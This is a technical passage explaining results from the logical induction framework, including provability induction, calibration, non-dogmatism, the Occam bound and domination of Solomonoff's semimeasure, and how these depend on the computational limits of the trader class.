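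To prove that exponential-time traders can't exploit this thinned market, suppose that a trader taking at most c·2^(nᶜ) steps on day n does exploit it. A second trader can copy the first in the full market by placing the first trader's day-n order on day 2^(2ⁿ), with the day numbers translated, and not trading on other days. Since 2^(2ⁿ) eventually exceeds c·2^(nᶜ) for any c, the copy runs in polynomial time. Its holdings don't change between trading days, and the set of plausible worlds can only shrink, so its possible loss stays bounded. It gains as much as the original, so it exploits the full market, which is impossible.

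The converse is false. A market could take its prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) from an exponential-time inductor and price every sentence at 0 on all other days. The prices of theorems would then jump between 0 and nearly 1 forever, so the full market would not even converge.

The argument also works for slower classes of traders. A linear-time trader has about n² steps on day n², so an inductor built against linear-time traders withstands quadratic-time traders if its prices are read only on days n². If they are read only on days 2ⁿ, it withstands all polynomial-time traders, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any polynomial in n. A designer who uses linear-time traders can therefore recover every guarantee in this section by looking up the price of the nth sentence on day 2ⁿ.

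This is often a much longer wait than a particular sequence needs. If the 100th sentence takes 100³ steps to write, a linear-time trader can reach it on about day one million, ignoring bookkeeping, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Someone also has to compute the market up to the chosen day. A result about programs that predict a sequence of bits, from the post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, suggests that some extra computation is unavoidable. The post compares predictors by the probability they give to the true sequence, and proves that a predictor with running time of order f(n) cannot in general match, up to a constant factor, every other predictor with that running time.

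### Relationships between new sentences

Provability induction implies that "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" gets a price near $1, but it does not determine the prices of "prg(n) is 0", "prg(n) is 1" and "prg(n) is 2". Each of these three sequences may contain both true and false sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three prices on day n approaches $1. The same holds for any fixed number of sequences if, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of the nth sentences is true.

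The trader buys one share of each sentence if the prices add up to less than 1 − ε and sells one of each if they add up to more than 1 + ε. It then holds the position until each plausible world has exactly one true sentence among them. Unlike the coherence traders for fixed sentences, it can't wait for the proof before trading, because day n is long past by the time prg(n) finishes. If it sells the three shares for $1.20, there may still be a plausible world in which all three sentences are true and it owes $3. It therefore has to limit its unsettled positions, as the provability trader does.

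It also needs orders that can include several sentences. If the rules allow only one sentence per order, the provability trader is unaffected, so the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1. But the guarantee about the sum is in doubt, for the same reason that the double-negation guarantee is in doubt when the sentence changes every day.

*Affine coherence* extends this result to every linear inequality. It covers sequences of bundles, one for each n, that combine cash with positive or negative numbers of shares in several sentences. A program must be able to write the bundles in polynomial time, and the total size of each must stay below some constant. The numbers of shares may depend continuously on the market's prices. If every world consistent with the theory values each bundle at b or more, the market's valuation of the nth bundle on day n is at least b in the limit. For example,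 if "helper(n) gives an error" always implies "prg(n) is 0", the price of the second sentence is at least the price of the first, minus an amount that shrinks to zero. If exactly three of seven sentences are true for each n, their prices eventually add up to about 3, even if nobody can yet tell which three.

The limit on bundle size matters more for selling than for buying. Suppose that on day n there are n sentences of which exactly one is true. Buying all of them for 80 cents can't lose more than 80 cents, so the provability trader's method still works and the sum of their prices can't stay too low. Selling all of them for $1.20 could cost nearly n dollars in a plausible world where they are all true. To bound its risk, the trader could sell only about 1/n of a share of each, and its gain would shrink in proportion. The proof therefore gives no upper bound on the sum for sets that keep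 growing.

### Keeping prices right after day n

Under *persistence of knowledge*, if the limit prices of φₙ approach a pattern pₙ that a program can compute in polynomial time, the price of φₙ stays close to pₙ on every day from day n onwards, and the largest error shrinks to zero as n grows. So for large n, the market can't price φₙ at $1 on day n and 50 cents the next day. For a sequence of theorems, pₙ is 1, so their prices stay close to $1 even before proofs are found.

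*Preemptive learning* covers sentences whose limit prices follow no such pattern. Suppose φₙ says that a digit of π at some enormous position, different for each n, is a 7. Each sentence's price eventually gets close to 0% or 100%, but there may be no efficient program that can tell which. If the price of φₙ always reaches at least 10% at some time on or after day n, then for large n it is already at least about 10% on day n. The same holds for upper bounds, so if the price always falls to 10% or less at some such time, it is already at most about 10% on day n. The theorem rules out delay in these price changes, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right price.

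The trader for preemptive learning buys φₙ on day n if its price is low and sells it when the price rises. Its profit doesn't depend on any theorem, but it can go deep into debt while it waits to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $1 every day and sells the purchase from day n for $2 on day 4n. Every purchase doubles its money, but after n days the trader has spent n dollars and received only about n/2, so its debt grows without limit.

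A lemma about return on investment solves this problem. Suppose a new trader starts each day, and each is guaranteed an eventual profit of at least a fixed fraction ε of the number of shares it trades. If the traders can be run together efficiently and their trading volumes are predictable from the market's prices, then in a logical inductor those volumes must shrink to zero along the sequence. Otherwise a combined trader could exploit the market by copying them all, scaled down so that its open positions never total more than one share.

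The combined trader counts a position as finished once less than ε/3 of the position's total volume remains to be traded and every plausible world values the holdings so far at no less than 2ε/3 of that volume. The remaining trades can lose at most ε/3 of the volume, so at least ε/3 is safe. To check these conditions, the trader has to look for proofs and also recompute old market prices to calculate what the old orders came to. This may take a very long time, but the trader can wait, because the market is computable and the trader's time limit keeps rising.

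The proof of persistence uses the same lemma but arranges the traders differently. If each sentence had its own trader, that trader might have to buy again every time the price dipped, and its trading volume would be unpredictable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead assign a trader to each day k. It buys every cheap sentence among the first k and sells them all together once every price has recovered. A fixed cap on the number of sentences per order therefore excludes this trader.

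The proofs of persistence and preemptive learning need traders with longer formulas than the proof of provability induction does. The provability trader refers to the price of each sentence on only one day, which makes n prices by day n. The traders for the other two guarantees keep checking the prices of old sentences, so their formulas refer to about n²/2 prices. Each reference includes a date and a sentence, so writing them all takes slightly more than n² steps even when the sentences are short. A class with n² steps a day can therefore enforce provability induction for the prg sentences on time, but the published proofs of the other two guarantees narrowly fail for it.

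The proof of affine coherence first shows that the limit prices satisfy the inequality, using a trader that buys the same underpriced bundle every day, as in the proof of limit coherence. It then uses persistence to show that the prices on day n satisfy it too. The paper's appendix derives provability induction from affine coherence, but the direct proof works with much weaker traders.

### Consistency and halting

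Several results follow from provability induction in a line or two of proof, because each sentence in the sequence can be settled by a finite computation. In the table, f can be any computable function, however fast it grows.

| Sentence on day n | Condition | Price approaches | What the trader has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols | Peano arithmetic is consistent | 1 | A fixed template and n |
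| Set theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols | Set theory is consistent | 1 | A fixed template and n |
| The nth theory on a list is inconsistent | Every theory on the list is inconsistent | 1 | The nth theory's axioms, or a program for them |
| The nth program halts on the nth input | All of them halt | 1 | The program and its input |
| The nth program halts on the nth input | The theory proves that none of them halts | 0 | The program and its input |
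| The nth program halts on the nth input within f(n) steps | None of them ever halts | 0 | The program, its input, f and n |

The trader doesn't have to calculate f(n), because the sentence specifies it with a definition of f and the number n, even if f(n) is too large to write out. For the two consistency results in the table, only n changes from day to day, so the new sentence on day one million is the fixed template with a seven-digit number in it. The lean provability trader therefore needs about n log n steps, and both results still hold on time for a class of traders with n² steps a day.

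The results about inconsistent theories and halting programs take equally little computation if the sequence has a simple form, such as one fixed program run on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the nth program is n³ characters long, the results face the same delays as for any other long sentences. The programs' running time doesn't affect the trader's work, because the trader buys without first running them to the end. A longer run only delays the proof and therefore the trader's profit.

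Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the consistency results alone are not impressive, since a method that assumes every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would also satisfy them. But that method could take arbitrarily long to recognize an inconsistent theory. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor must, by day n, price the claim that the nth theory is inconsistent close to $1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found by then.

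The last row of the table also covers programs that never halt even though the theory can't prove that they don't. Running such a program for f(n) steps refutes the claim that it halts within f(n) steps, so provability induction applies to these claims. For any computable time limit f, the market's price for the claim that the program halts within f(n) steps must therefore go to 0, but its price for the claim that the program never halts need not go to 1. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem, because the market may price a program that halts after an enormous time just like one that runs forever.

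## Calibration and statistical patterns

Preemptive learning does not determine whether 10% is the right price for a claim about a distant digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with guarantees about sequences that mix true and false sentences. Their standard example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write down. Let φₙ be "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". Each sentence is short, and a long enough calculation would settle it. If no efficient method predicts these digits, a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches 10%.

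### Randomness relative to a market

A *weighting* gives each day n a number wₙ between 0 and 1 for how much it counts φₙ. The weighting is *divergent* if these numbers sum to infinity. It is *generable* if an efficient program can write a formula for each wₙ as a continuous function of the market's prices up to day n. For example, a generable weighting can pick out the prime-numbered days or, with a smoothed cutoff, the days on which φₙ costs more than 50 cents.

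Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the weighted fraction of true sentences,

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

approaches p for every generable divergent weighting. The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies states that if an efficient program can write such a sequence, the price of φₙ on day n approaches p. Independent coin flips with probability p would almost surely pass all these tests. For the digits of π, passing them is an assumption.

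Suppose the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days. The proof uses the trader from provability induction, with p in place of 1. Its one-share allowance now covers all sentences it has not yet confirmed as proved or refuted. Let uₙ be the number of shares of φₙ it buys on day n.

With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, the trader starts buying below 8 cents and buys as much as it can at 6 cents or less. About a tenth of its shares pay $1 and the rest pay nothing, so a share pays about 10 cents on average. The proof uses a gain of only ε/4, or 1 cent, per share, to allow for the fraction being slightly off. From some day on, a trader that has bought V shares is therefore worth at least V/100 − 1 dollars. V grows without limit for the same reason as in provability induction. A matching trader sells when the price is too high.

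The sentences have to be decidable because a sentence that never settled could take up part of the trader's one-share allowance forever. The lean version of the provability trader also works here if its routine searches for refutations as well as proofs, so n² steps a day are enough when the sentences are short.

### The weightings that the proof uses

The proof uses pseudorandomness only to show that about a fraction p of the trader's shares pay out. The only weightings that matter are therefore the purchases uₙ and the matching trader's sales vₙ, for each ε. A sharper theorem follows. Suppose the class contains both traders for every rational ε, and suppose that for each ε:

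- if the purchases have an infinite sum, the fraction of bought shares that pay out eventually stays above p − ε/4;
- if the sales have an infinite sum, the fraction of sold shares that pay out eventually stays below p + ε/4.

Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches p. The sequence only has to pass the tests that these traders run, which don't include a test on prime-numbered days.

The trader can lose money even when the plain fraction of true sentences is p. Suppose φₙ is true on even days and false on odd days, the price is always 20 cents, and the trader can confirm each sentence two days after buying it. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the trader buys a share on day 1, has no allowance left on day 2, and buys again on day 3. It buys only on odd days and loses 20 cents each time, although half of the sentences are true. A trader that buys only on even days would exploit this market, but a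 designer's fixed list of traders might not include one.

A fixed list may also lack the right threshold p. Suppose 13% of the sentences are true and the list has thresholds only at multiples of 10 cents. The price could then keep switching between 11 and 19 cents if it averaged 13, because each trader on the list either trades at both prices or at neither. A trader with a threshold at 13 cents would buy only at 11 and make a profit.

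### Correlated clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a sequence made up of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Every sentence in the kth cluster is the claim that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even. Someone who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But each cluster contains about 90% of all the sentences up to its end, so the fraction of true sentences is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most about 10% after a false one. Because this fraction keeps swinging, the sequence is not pseudorandom under the definition above.

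The *varied* version of the theorem covers such sequences by testing fewer weightings. Let f be a deferral function, such as the time needed to calculate the digit that φₙ is about. A weighting is *patient* with respect to f if its total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some constant. A patient weighting can't put much weight on a single cluster, because the whole cluster ends long before anyone can calculate the digit. If the fraction of true sentences approaches 50% under every patient generable divergent weighting, the price approaches 50% too.

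This version also lets the target depend on the date and on market prices. If φₙ is "this digit is 7" on odd days and "this digit is even" on even days, the price can come to alternate between 10% and 50%. The guarantee also has one-sided forms. If the sentences are true at least as often as the target specifies under all these weightings, the price is at least the target in the limit.

The trader in the varied proof counts a share of φₙ against its allowance until it has confirmed the outcome and day f(n) has passed, which makes its purchases a patient weighting. The trader in the simpler proof behaves similarly, since it never holds more than one share in unsettled sentences. The sharper theorem therefore already covers the clusters, provided that the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. This patience makes the trader very slow, because after buying one share it has to wait until an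 Ackermann digit has been calculated before it can buy another.

### Two roles for the trader class

The trader class determines which sequences count as pseudorandom and which sequences the market has to price. A smaller class can generate fewer weightings, so more sequences count as pseudorandom. But it can also generate fewer sequences on time, so the market has to price fewer of them.

Suppose a rule R takes about n³ steps on input n and outputs 1 for 10% of inputs. Let φₙ be "R outputs 1 on input n", and suppose the deductive process settles φₙ by day 2n. Even a linear-time trader can write down φₙ on day n. Suppose also that nothing a quadratic-time trader can compute, or read from the market's prices, helps it pick out the true sentences. Then the sequence is pseudorandom for quadratic-time traders. The lean frequency trader runs within quadratic time, so the market's price for φₙ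 approaches 10 cents.

A cubic-time trader can exploit that market. On day n it runs R and buys 1/n of a share if the output is 1, or sells the same amount if it is 0. Like the provability trader without memory, it can trade on a fixed schedule because outcomes arrive soon enough, and it never has more than one share at stake. At a price of 10 cents, it gains 90 cents per share on a tenth of the days and 10 cents on the rest, an average of 18 cents. Its trades up to day one million earn about $2.60, and the total grows without limit.

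This trader uses no memory and no prices. Against any market, its eventual gain from day n is the distance between the price of φₙ and its true value, divided by n. In a market that withstands cubic-time traders, these gains must have a finite sum, so the price must be near 0 or 1 on nearly all days. Large errors could still occur on rare, irregular days. A trader that rules them out must track its open positions by rerunning R on all earlier inputs, which takes about n⁴/4 steps a day.

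The theorem doesn't apply to a market that withstands cubic-time traders, even though such a market also withstands quadratic-time ones. Its prices are near 0 and 1 instead of 10 cents, and generable weightings can depend on those prices. The weighting "φₙ costs more than 50 cents" picks out almost exactly the true sentences, and a quadratic-time trader can write it easily, so the sequence is not pseudorandom relative to this market.

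Quadratic-time traders force the price to be 10 cents only in markets where the prices don't indicate which sentences are true. A weak class of traders allows such uninformative prices, but it doesn't push more informative prices back to the average.

### Calibration and recurring unbiasedness

The theorems above start with a pattern in the sentences and conclude that the prices follow it. Calibration concerns whether a pattern in the prices matches how often the sentences are true. If the market often prices φₙ at about 80 cents on day n, about 80% of those sentences should be true.

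The *recurring calibration* theorem guarantees calibration only in part. Suppose the price of φₙ falls between a and b on infinitely many days (with smoothed cutoffs). If the fraction of true sentences on those days converges, its limit lies between a and b. Otherwise, it still has a limit point between a and b. A price of 50% can therefore look badly wrong at the end of each cluster, although the fraction of true sentences keeps passing through 50%.

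Checking conditional probabilities, though a natural way to deal with such correlations, could give a useless price for φₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the first n − 1 sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values. If the price were computed from all these cases, exponentially many small errors would add up.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true too rarely can repair the record by giving 80% to some sentences that are certainly true. A stronger guarantee, *recurring unbiasedness*, makes this harder. For any generable divergent weighting, the market's *bias* is the weighted average of price minus truth value. Recurring unbiasedness guarantees that zero is a limit point of the bias, so if the bias converges, it converges to zero. Recurring calibration follows if the weighting picks out the days on which the price is between a and b.

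Which biases count depends on which weightings the traders can generate. In the example with rule R, the bias of a constant 10-cent price approaches zero on every weighting that a quadratic-time trader can generate, but it is −0.9 on the weighting that picks out the true sentences, which takes cubic time to generate.

To prove the theorem, suppose that from some day on the bias stays below −2ε, so prices are too low on average. A trader can start a run on some later day k and each day buy ε/(1 + k) times that day's weight in shares, until it has bought one share in total. The bias also includes days before the run, but the purchases are small enough that those days account for at most ε of the expected gain of 2ε, so the run gains at least ε. The published proof starts a run every day and combines the runs using the lemma about return on investment.

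If the weighting depends only on the date, a simpler trader is enough. It makes one run, waits until it can confirm the outcome of every sentence it has bought, and then starts the next. It never has more than $1 at stake, and it gains at least ε per run. It uses no past or present prices and includes only one sentence in each order, so this form of recurring unbiasedness survives in a class whose traders have no memory of prices.

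Progress is slow because each run has to outweigh everything before it. With ε = 0.1 and a weight of 1 every day, a run that starts on day 99 lasts 1,000 days. Each run takes about 11 times as long as the one before, so a trader that starts on day 1 finishes only five runs by day one million, even if every sentence settles immediately.

Calibration requires traders with more memory. If the weighting selects days on which the price is near 80 cents, the number of shares a trader has bought so far in a run depends on past prices. A trader without access to those prices can't tell when to stop, so recurring calibration may not hold for a class of such traders.

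### Feedback between bets

*Unbiasedness from feedback* guarantees that the bias converges to zero, even if the fraction of true sentences keeps fluctuating, but only for certain weightings. The weighting must be zero except on a schedule of days set by a deferral function, and there must be time to work out whether each scheduled day's sentence is true by the next scheduled day.

The trader starts with a notional $1. On each scheduled day it sells its shares in the previous sentence and buys shares in the next, in a quantity equal to ε times its wealth times the day's weight. A share can't lose more than $1, so each bet loses at most a fraction ε of the trader's wealth, and the trader can never lose more than its original dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes a fraction of their current wealth on each bet.

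Because the bets scale with wealth, gains and losses multiply instead of adding. Whenever the bias is below −3ε, the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least ε² times the total weight so far, minus a constant that depends on the early days. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 bets of weight 1, the logarithm is at least 10 minus the constant, so the trader has at least about $22,000 divided by a fixed factor. The bias only has to fall below −3ε infinitely often, and prices may be too high in between. The trader in the previous proof could go broke then, which is why recurring unbiasedness gives only a limit point.

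The betting trader sells its shares at the market price without checking whether its last sentence was true, so the proof requires that price to be close to $1 or $0 by the next scheduled day. Other traders in the class move it there. By then they have had time to work out the outcome, so they can buy the sentence if it is true and sell it if it is false, as in provability induction. If no trader in the class is fast enough, a share that cost 30 cents may still cost 30 cents on that day, and the betting trader gains nothing from having been right.

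The published theorem requires that computing each outcome take time at most proportional to the number of the next scheduled day, but the proof works for any polynomial in that number. If traders have a tighter time limit, the bets must be further apart. Suppose deciding whether φₙ is true takes n³ steps, as with rule R, and the first bet is on day 10. Ignoring constant factors, the schedule depends on the traders' time limit as follows.

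| Steps allowed on day n | Earliest next bet after day n | Bets by day one million |
|---|---|---|
| n | Day n³ | 2 |
| n² | Day n^1.5 | 5 |
| n⁴ | Day n + 1 | 999,991 |

The last row uses n⁴ steps so that the traders can also recalculate all earlier outcomes for their bookkeeping. On the sparser schedules, this adds little to the time needed to calculate the latest outcome. For weightings with more frequent bets, the slower classes still have recurring unbiasedness, but this proof does not show that the bias converges.

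### Traders that see the deductive process

In the original definition, a trader must compute for itself which sentences the deductive process has settled. A modified definition gives the trader's program, on day n, every sentence the deductive process revealed by day n − 1. The program may run in time polynomial in n and the total length of those sentences. The definition of exploitation and the algorithm carry over with natural changes.

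The modification allows the use of data that no program could calculate. For example, the deductive process could reveal a sensor's output, 1 or 0, each day, or the result of a coin flip. The modification also gives weak traders the outcomes that unbiasedness from feedback requires. A trader can buy one share of each newly proved sentence and sell one share of each newly refuted one. Every plausible world already agrees about these sentences, so the trader takes no risk and has no open positions to track. It gains the full difference between each price and the sentence's truth value. In a market this trader cannot exploit, those differences have a finite sum, so the prices of newly settled sentences are soon almost exactly right.

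The gap between bets then depends on the deductive process instead of the traders' speed. In the example with rule R, the process settles φₙ by day 2n, so a trader that bets on day 10 can bet again on days 21, 43, 87 and so on. By day one million it has made 17 bets, whereas a linear-time trader that has to calculate the outcomes itself has made two.

Seeing outcomes also helps when a fixed list of thresholds lacks the right one. A trader can track the fraction of settled sentences that were true and buy when the price is more than a small margin below it. If 13% of the sentences are true, the trader's threshold approaches 13 cents minus the margin, even if the designer doesn't know that percentage. One such trader for each margin can replace the list of thresholds, as long as the sequence also looks random on the days when the trader buys.

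The deductive process reveals the output of R only after day n, so quadratic-time traders still can't predict it, and the price may stay at 10 cents. They also can't write a sentence of n³ characters on day n. The betting trader still needs two old prices for each completed bet to calculate its wealth, and when bets are widely spaced, most of these prices are far too old for a ten-day memory.

The time limit in the modified definition can also make the traders much stronger than intended. If the deductive process lists every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, the list grows exponentially with n. A trader whose time is proportional to the length of the list has exponential time, which is more than enough to run R. To keep the traders weak, a designer could let them look up individual sentences in the list and count each lookup against a time limit that depends only on n.

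## Undecidable sentences, simplicity bounds and conditioning

The calibration guarantees cover sentences that a long enough calculation would settle, but no calculation can settle some sentences. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, they neither prove nor refute their own consistency, so the claim that they are consistent will always be true in some plausible worlds and false in others. The same holds for a new symbol b that stands for a sentence and appears in none of the axioms.

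Garrabrant and colleagues prove a guarantee called *non-dogmatism*, which covers undecidable sentences because it keeps the limit price of a sentence above 0 unless the theory refutes it, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. They relate this to Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. The rule matters because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor need only satisfy the rule in the limit. A market that prices every sentence at 0 on day 23 can still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited gain from one bad day.

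### Buying on the way down

The trader used to prove non-dogmatism starts with $1. It buys one share of φ when the price of φ falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. If the price sinks to 0, the trader keeps buying shares forever. As long as the theory doesn't refute φ, there is a plausible world in which φ is true and every share is worth $1. The trader's best-case worth therefore has no upper bound, and the trader exploits the market. A matching trader sells φ as the price rises towards $1.

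Dividing the trader into pieces can make its orders continuous. Piece j buys at most one share in total, starting when the price falls below 2⁻ʲ dollars and buying at full strength at half that price. If the price settles at 1 cent, only the first six pieces ever buy, so the trader's gain is limited. The guarantee therefore keeps the limit price above 0 but doesn't specify how far above.

This trader is never guaranteed a profit. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* divides the paper's proofs into those that use arbitrage, where the trader profits in every possible world, and "Occamian" ones, where it profits in some possible world. Non-dogmatism holds only if the definition of exploitation counts a gain in a single plausible world. If exploitation required a gain in every plausible world, a logical inductor for the theory plus "not φ" would also qualify as a logical inductor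 for the theory alone, and its price for φ would converge to 0.

A class needs only one such trader for each sentence, and a single program can run them all with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The trader has to keep track of how many shares it has bought, but its formulas don't need past prices. It can trade on day t, spend the following days recalculating the market's price on day t, and trade again only when it has finished. Its holdings are then plain numbers, and the only price in its next order is the one on the day it places that order. Trading this rarely will still catch a price that sinks to 0 and stays there, though it might miss the swings that the convergence trader relies on.

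### Infinitely many axioms at once

Non-dogmatism about single sentences does not guarantee that a whole theory has a positive limit price. The usual axioms of set theory form an infinite list. If they were independent and each had a limit price of 50 cents, the first ten together would have a price of about a tenth of a cent, and the price of the first n together would go to 0 as n grows.

*Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. If a program lists sentences, however slowly, and they can all be true together with the theory, then their limit prices are all at least some fixed ε > 0. So if the nth sentence states that the first n axioms of set theory are all true, set theory as a whole has positive probability, provided it is consistent.

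The proof uses a numbered series of traders. Trader k buys at most k + 1 shares in total, all in listed sentences priced below 1/(k + 1) dollars. Trader 99, for example, buys up to 100 shares for less than 1 cent each, and buys at full strength when the price is half a cent or less. If some listed sentence has a limit price below half a cent, this trader eventually owns 100 shares. They cost at most $1 and are worth $100 in a world where every listed sentence is true.

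Each trader in the series can gain only a limited amount, so none of them exploits the market alone. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them with a lemma on *parametric traders*, a series in which trader k risks at most $1 and can be at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world. For each positive integer j, the combined trader runs trader j·2ʲ with weight 2⁻ʲ, so traders 2, 8 and 24 get weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Trader j·2ʲ can then contribute at least j dollars, while the others together lose at most $1. The combined trader can therefore be at least j − 1 dollars ahead for every j, so it exploits the market. The whole series must run within one polynomial time limit, because otherwise the combined trader could not run it.

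The trader can be slow to find the listed sentences, because it can fill the gap with a trivial truth while the program is still computing the next one. It goes through the list repeatedly (φ₁, then φ₁ and φ₂, then φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃), so each sentence comes up infinitely often. A sentence whose limit price is too low is underpriced on every sufficiently late day, so the trader can still buy it whenever it comes up.

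### A lower bound from simplicity

The *Occam bound* says how the minimum price depends on the sentence. It uses *prefix complexity*, written κ(φ), which is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. No valid input may be the beginning of another, and it follows that the numbers 2^(−κ(φ)) for all sentences add up to at most 1. The theorem states that some constant C above 0 satisfies

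P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ))

for every φ that the theory doesn't refute, where P∞(φ) is the limit price. In the same way, the price of a sentence that the theory doesn't prove is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)). A sentence with a 20-bit description therefore has a limit price of at least about C/1,000,000. The theorem doesn't say how large C is, and C depends on both the market and the choice of universal computer.

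Trader k in this proof buys up to k + 1 shares of every sentence φ that costs less than 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ and therefore at most $1 in total. If the bound fails for every C, then for every k, trader k buys its full k + 1 shares of some sentence, and the lemma on parametric traders applies again.

No program can compute κ(φ), but the trader can approximate it from above by running all possible inputs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one so far that prints φ. Its estimate of 2^(−κ(φ)) can only rise, so it may buy too little for a long time but never spends too much. A late discovery does no harm because the price is too low in the limit, so the trader can still buy at a low price afterwards.

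### Predicting a sequence of bits

Let b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on be new symbols that the axioms don't mention, representing the bits of an unknown sequence. For a finite string σ, let P∞(σ) be the limit price of the claim that the sequence begins with σ. These prices are the market's predictions about a sequence that the axioms don't determine.

The standard of comparison is a *universal semimeasure* M, from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s on ideal prediction. One way to define it is to feed random coin flips to a universal computer and let M(σ) be the probability that its output begins with σ. M is a semimeasure because the computer may stop printing, so M(σ0) and M(σ1) can add up to less than M(σ). No program computes M exactly, but a program can approximate it from below.

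Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ *dominates* M, meaning that P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for some constant C above 0 and every string σ. If a 100-bit program prints the true sequence, M assigns each prefix of that sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the market assigns each at least C · 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the market's conditional price for the correct next bit is below 50 cents, the prefix that includes that bit has less than half the price of the one before it. If C is 1/1,000, this happens fewer than 110 times in the infinite sequence.

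The Occam bound is too weak for this conclusion because a description of the first n bits usually has to specify n as well. That takes about log n bits, so the bound falls roughly as 1/n even for a very simple sequence. M adds up the probabilities of all the programs whose output begins with σ, and for such a sequence it never falls below a fixed positive level.

The trader for domination has a budget of $1 and buys strings priced far below its current estimate of M. The proof uses the trader's average payout according to M, because there may be no world in which all its shares pay. For example, a sequence can't begin with both 00 and 01. Trader k pays less than M(σ)/(2(k + 1)) per share, so its average payout is at least 2(k + 1) dollars for each dollar it spends. If domination fails, the average total payout eventually reaches k + 1 dollars. At least one sequence must pay as much as the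 average, so after spending at most $1, the trader can be k dollars ahead.

However, M does not dominate P∞. The proof uses the sequences whose ith bit is 0 if the ith program halts and prints 0, 1 if it halts and prints 1, and either value otherwise. A program can list these requirements by running all programs in parallel, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives the set of such sequences a positive probability. If M did too, a program could compute one of the sequences by taking a weighted majority vote on each bit. But no program can compute such a sequence, because a second program could use it to look up the bit at the second program's own index and print the opposite. For a similar reason, conditioning M on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one after another is not a sound way to get probabilities for mathematics. M's probability that all the axioms hold together goes to 0 as axioms are added,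 so the conditional probabilities can be badly behaved.

### Slow traders and narrow ones

Linear-time traders are enough for all these bounds if the prices converge. As the section on timely learning showed, a market that withstands linear-time traders also withstands polynomial-time traders when read only on days 2ⁿ. The limit prices on those days therefore satisfy non-dogmatism, the Occam bound and the other bounds. If the full market converges, it has the same limit prices. The guarantees on days 2ⁿ don't make the full market converge, but a class allowed slightly more than linear time contains the trader that enforces convergence.

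Restricting which programs the traders can run weakens the guarantees more. Suppose each trader on a designer's finite list trades only a fixed, finite set of sentences, and some new symbol b appears in none of them. Starting from any market that these traders can't exploit, we can change the price of every sentence containing b to what it would be if b were false. This doesn't affect any trader on the list, but the price of b is now always 0, even though the theory doesn't refute b.

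However, a few well-chosen traders, including one for convergence, are enough for all the bounds in this section. In the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one commenter argues that an inductor built from only the first N traders still withstands those N. The critic replies that it keeps only finitely many of the paper's infinitely many properties. That is true of the timely guarantees but not necessarily of the limit ones, because a single trader can enforce a bound for every sentence, as the Occam trader does. A similar trader can run every program that might list a theory, back each list with the uniform non-dogmatism strategy, and give the pth program weight 2⁻ᵖ. It works without checking which lists are consistent, since it can't lose more than $1 in total.

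No single polynomial-time trader can do the same for provability induction, because some polynomial-time programs produce sentences too long for it to write on time. Timely guarantees for all polynomial-time sequences therefore need traders with ever higher time limits, whereas the limit guarantees need only one slow trader that eventually runs every program.

An infinite class can still be too narrow. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Suppose each automaton reads the sequence one bit at a time, and each of its states assigns a fixed probability to the next bit being 1. Let μ(σ) be the probability that an automaton gives to the string σ. A trader can bet $1 on this automaton by spending μ(σ) dollars on each string σ of a given length, later exchanging its shares for shares of longer strings in the same way. If prices don't change from day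 to day, then in a world whose sequence begins with σ, the trader's shares are worth μ(σ)/P(σ) dollars, where P(σ) is the price of σ.

If the market's price for each string is a weighted average of the probabilities from all automata, with a positive weight w for each, then P(σ) is at least w · μ(σ). The trader's shares are therefore never worth more than 1/w dollars, so no trader of this kind exploits the market.

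Suppose the true bits are 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. An automaton with K states that reads only zeros starts repeating its states within K steps. Once the runs of zeros are longer than 2K, the state just before each 1 has also occurred earlier in the same run, just before a 0. If that state gives probability q to a 1, these two occurrences multiply the automaton's probability for the whole string by q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, so each further square number divides the probability by at least 4. Every automaton's probability for the true sequence therefore goes to 0, and so does the market's price. Yet a very short program prints the sequence, so a class that can run every program would keep the sequence's price above some positive number.

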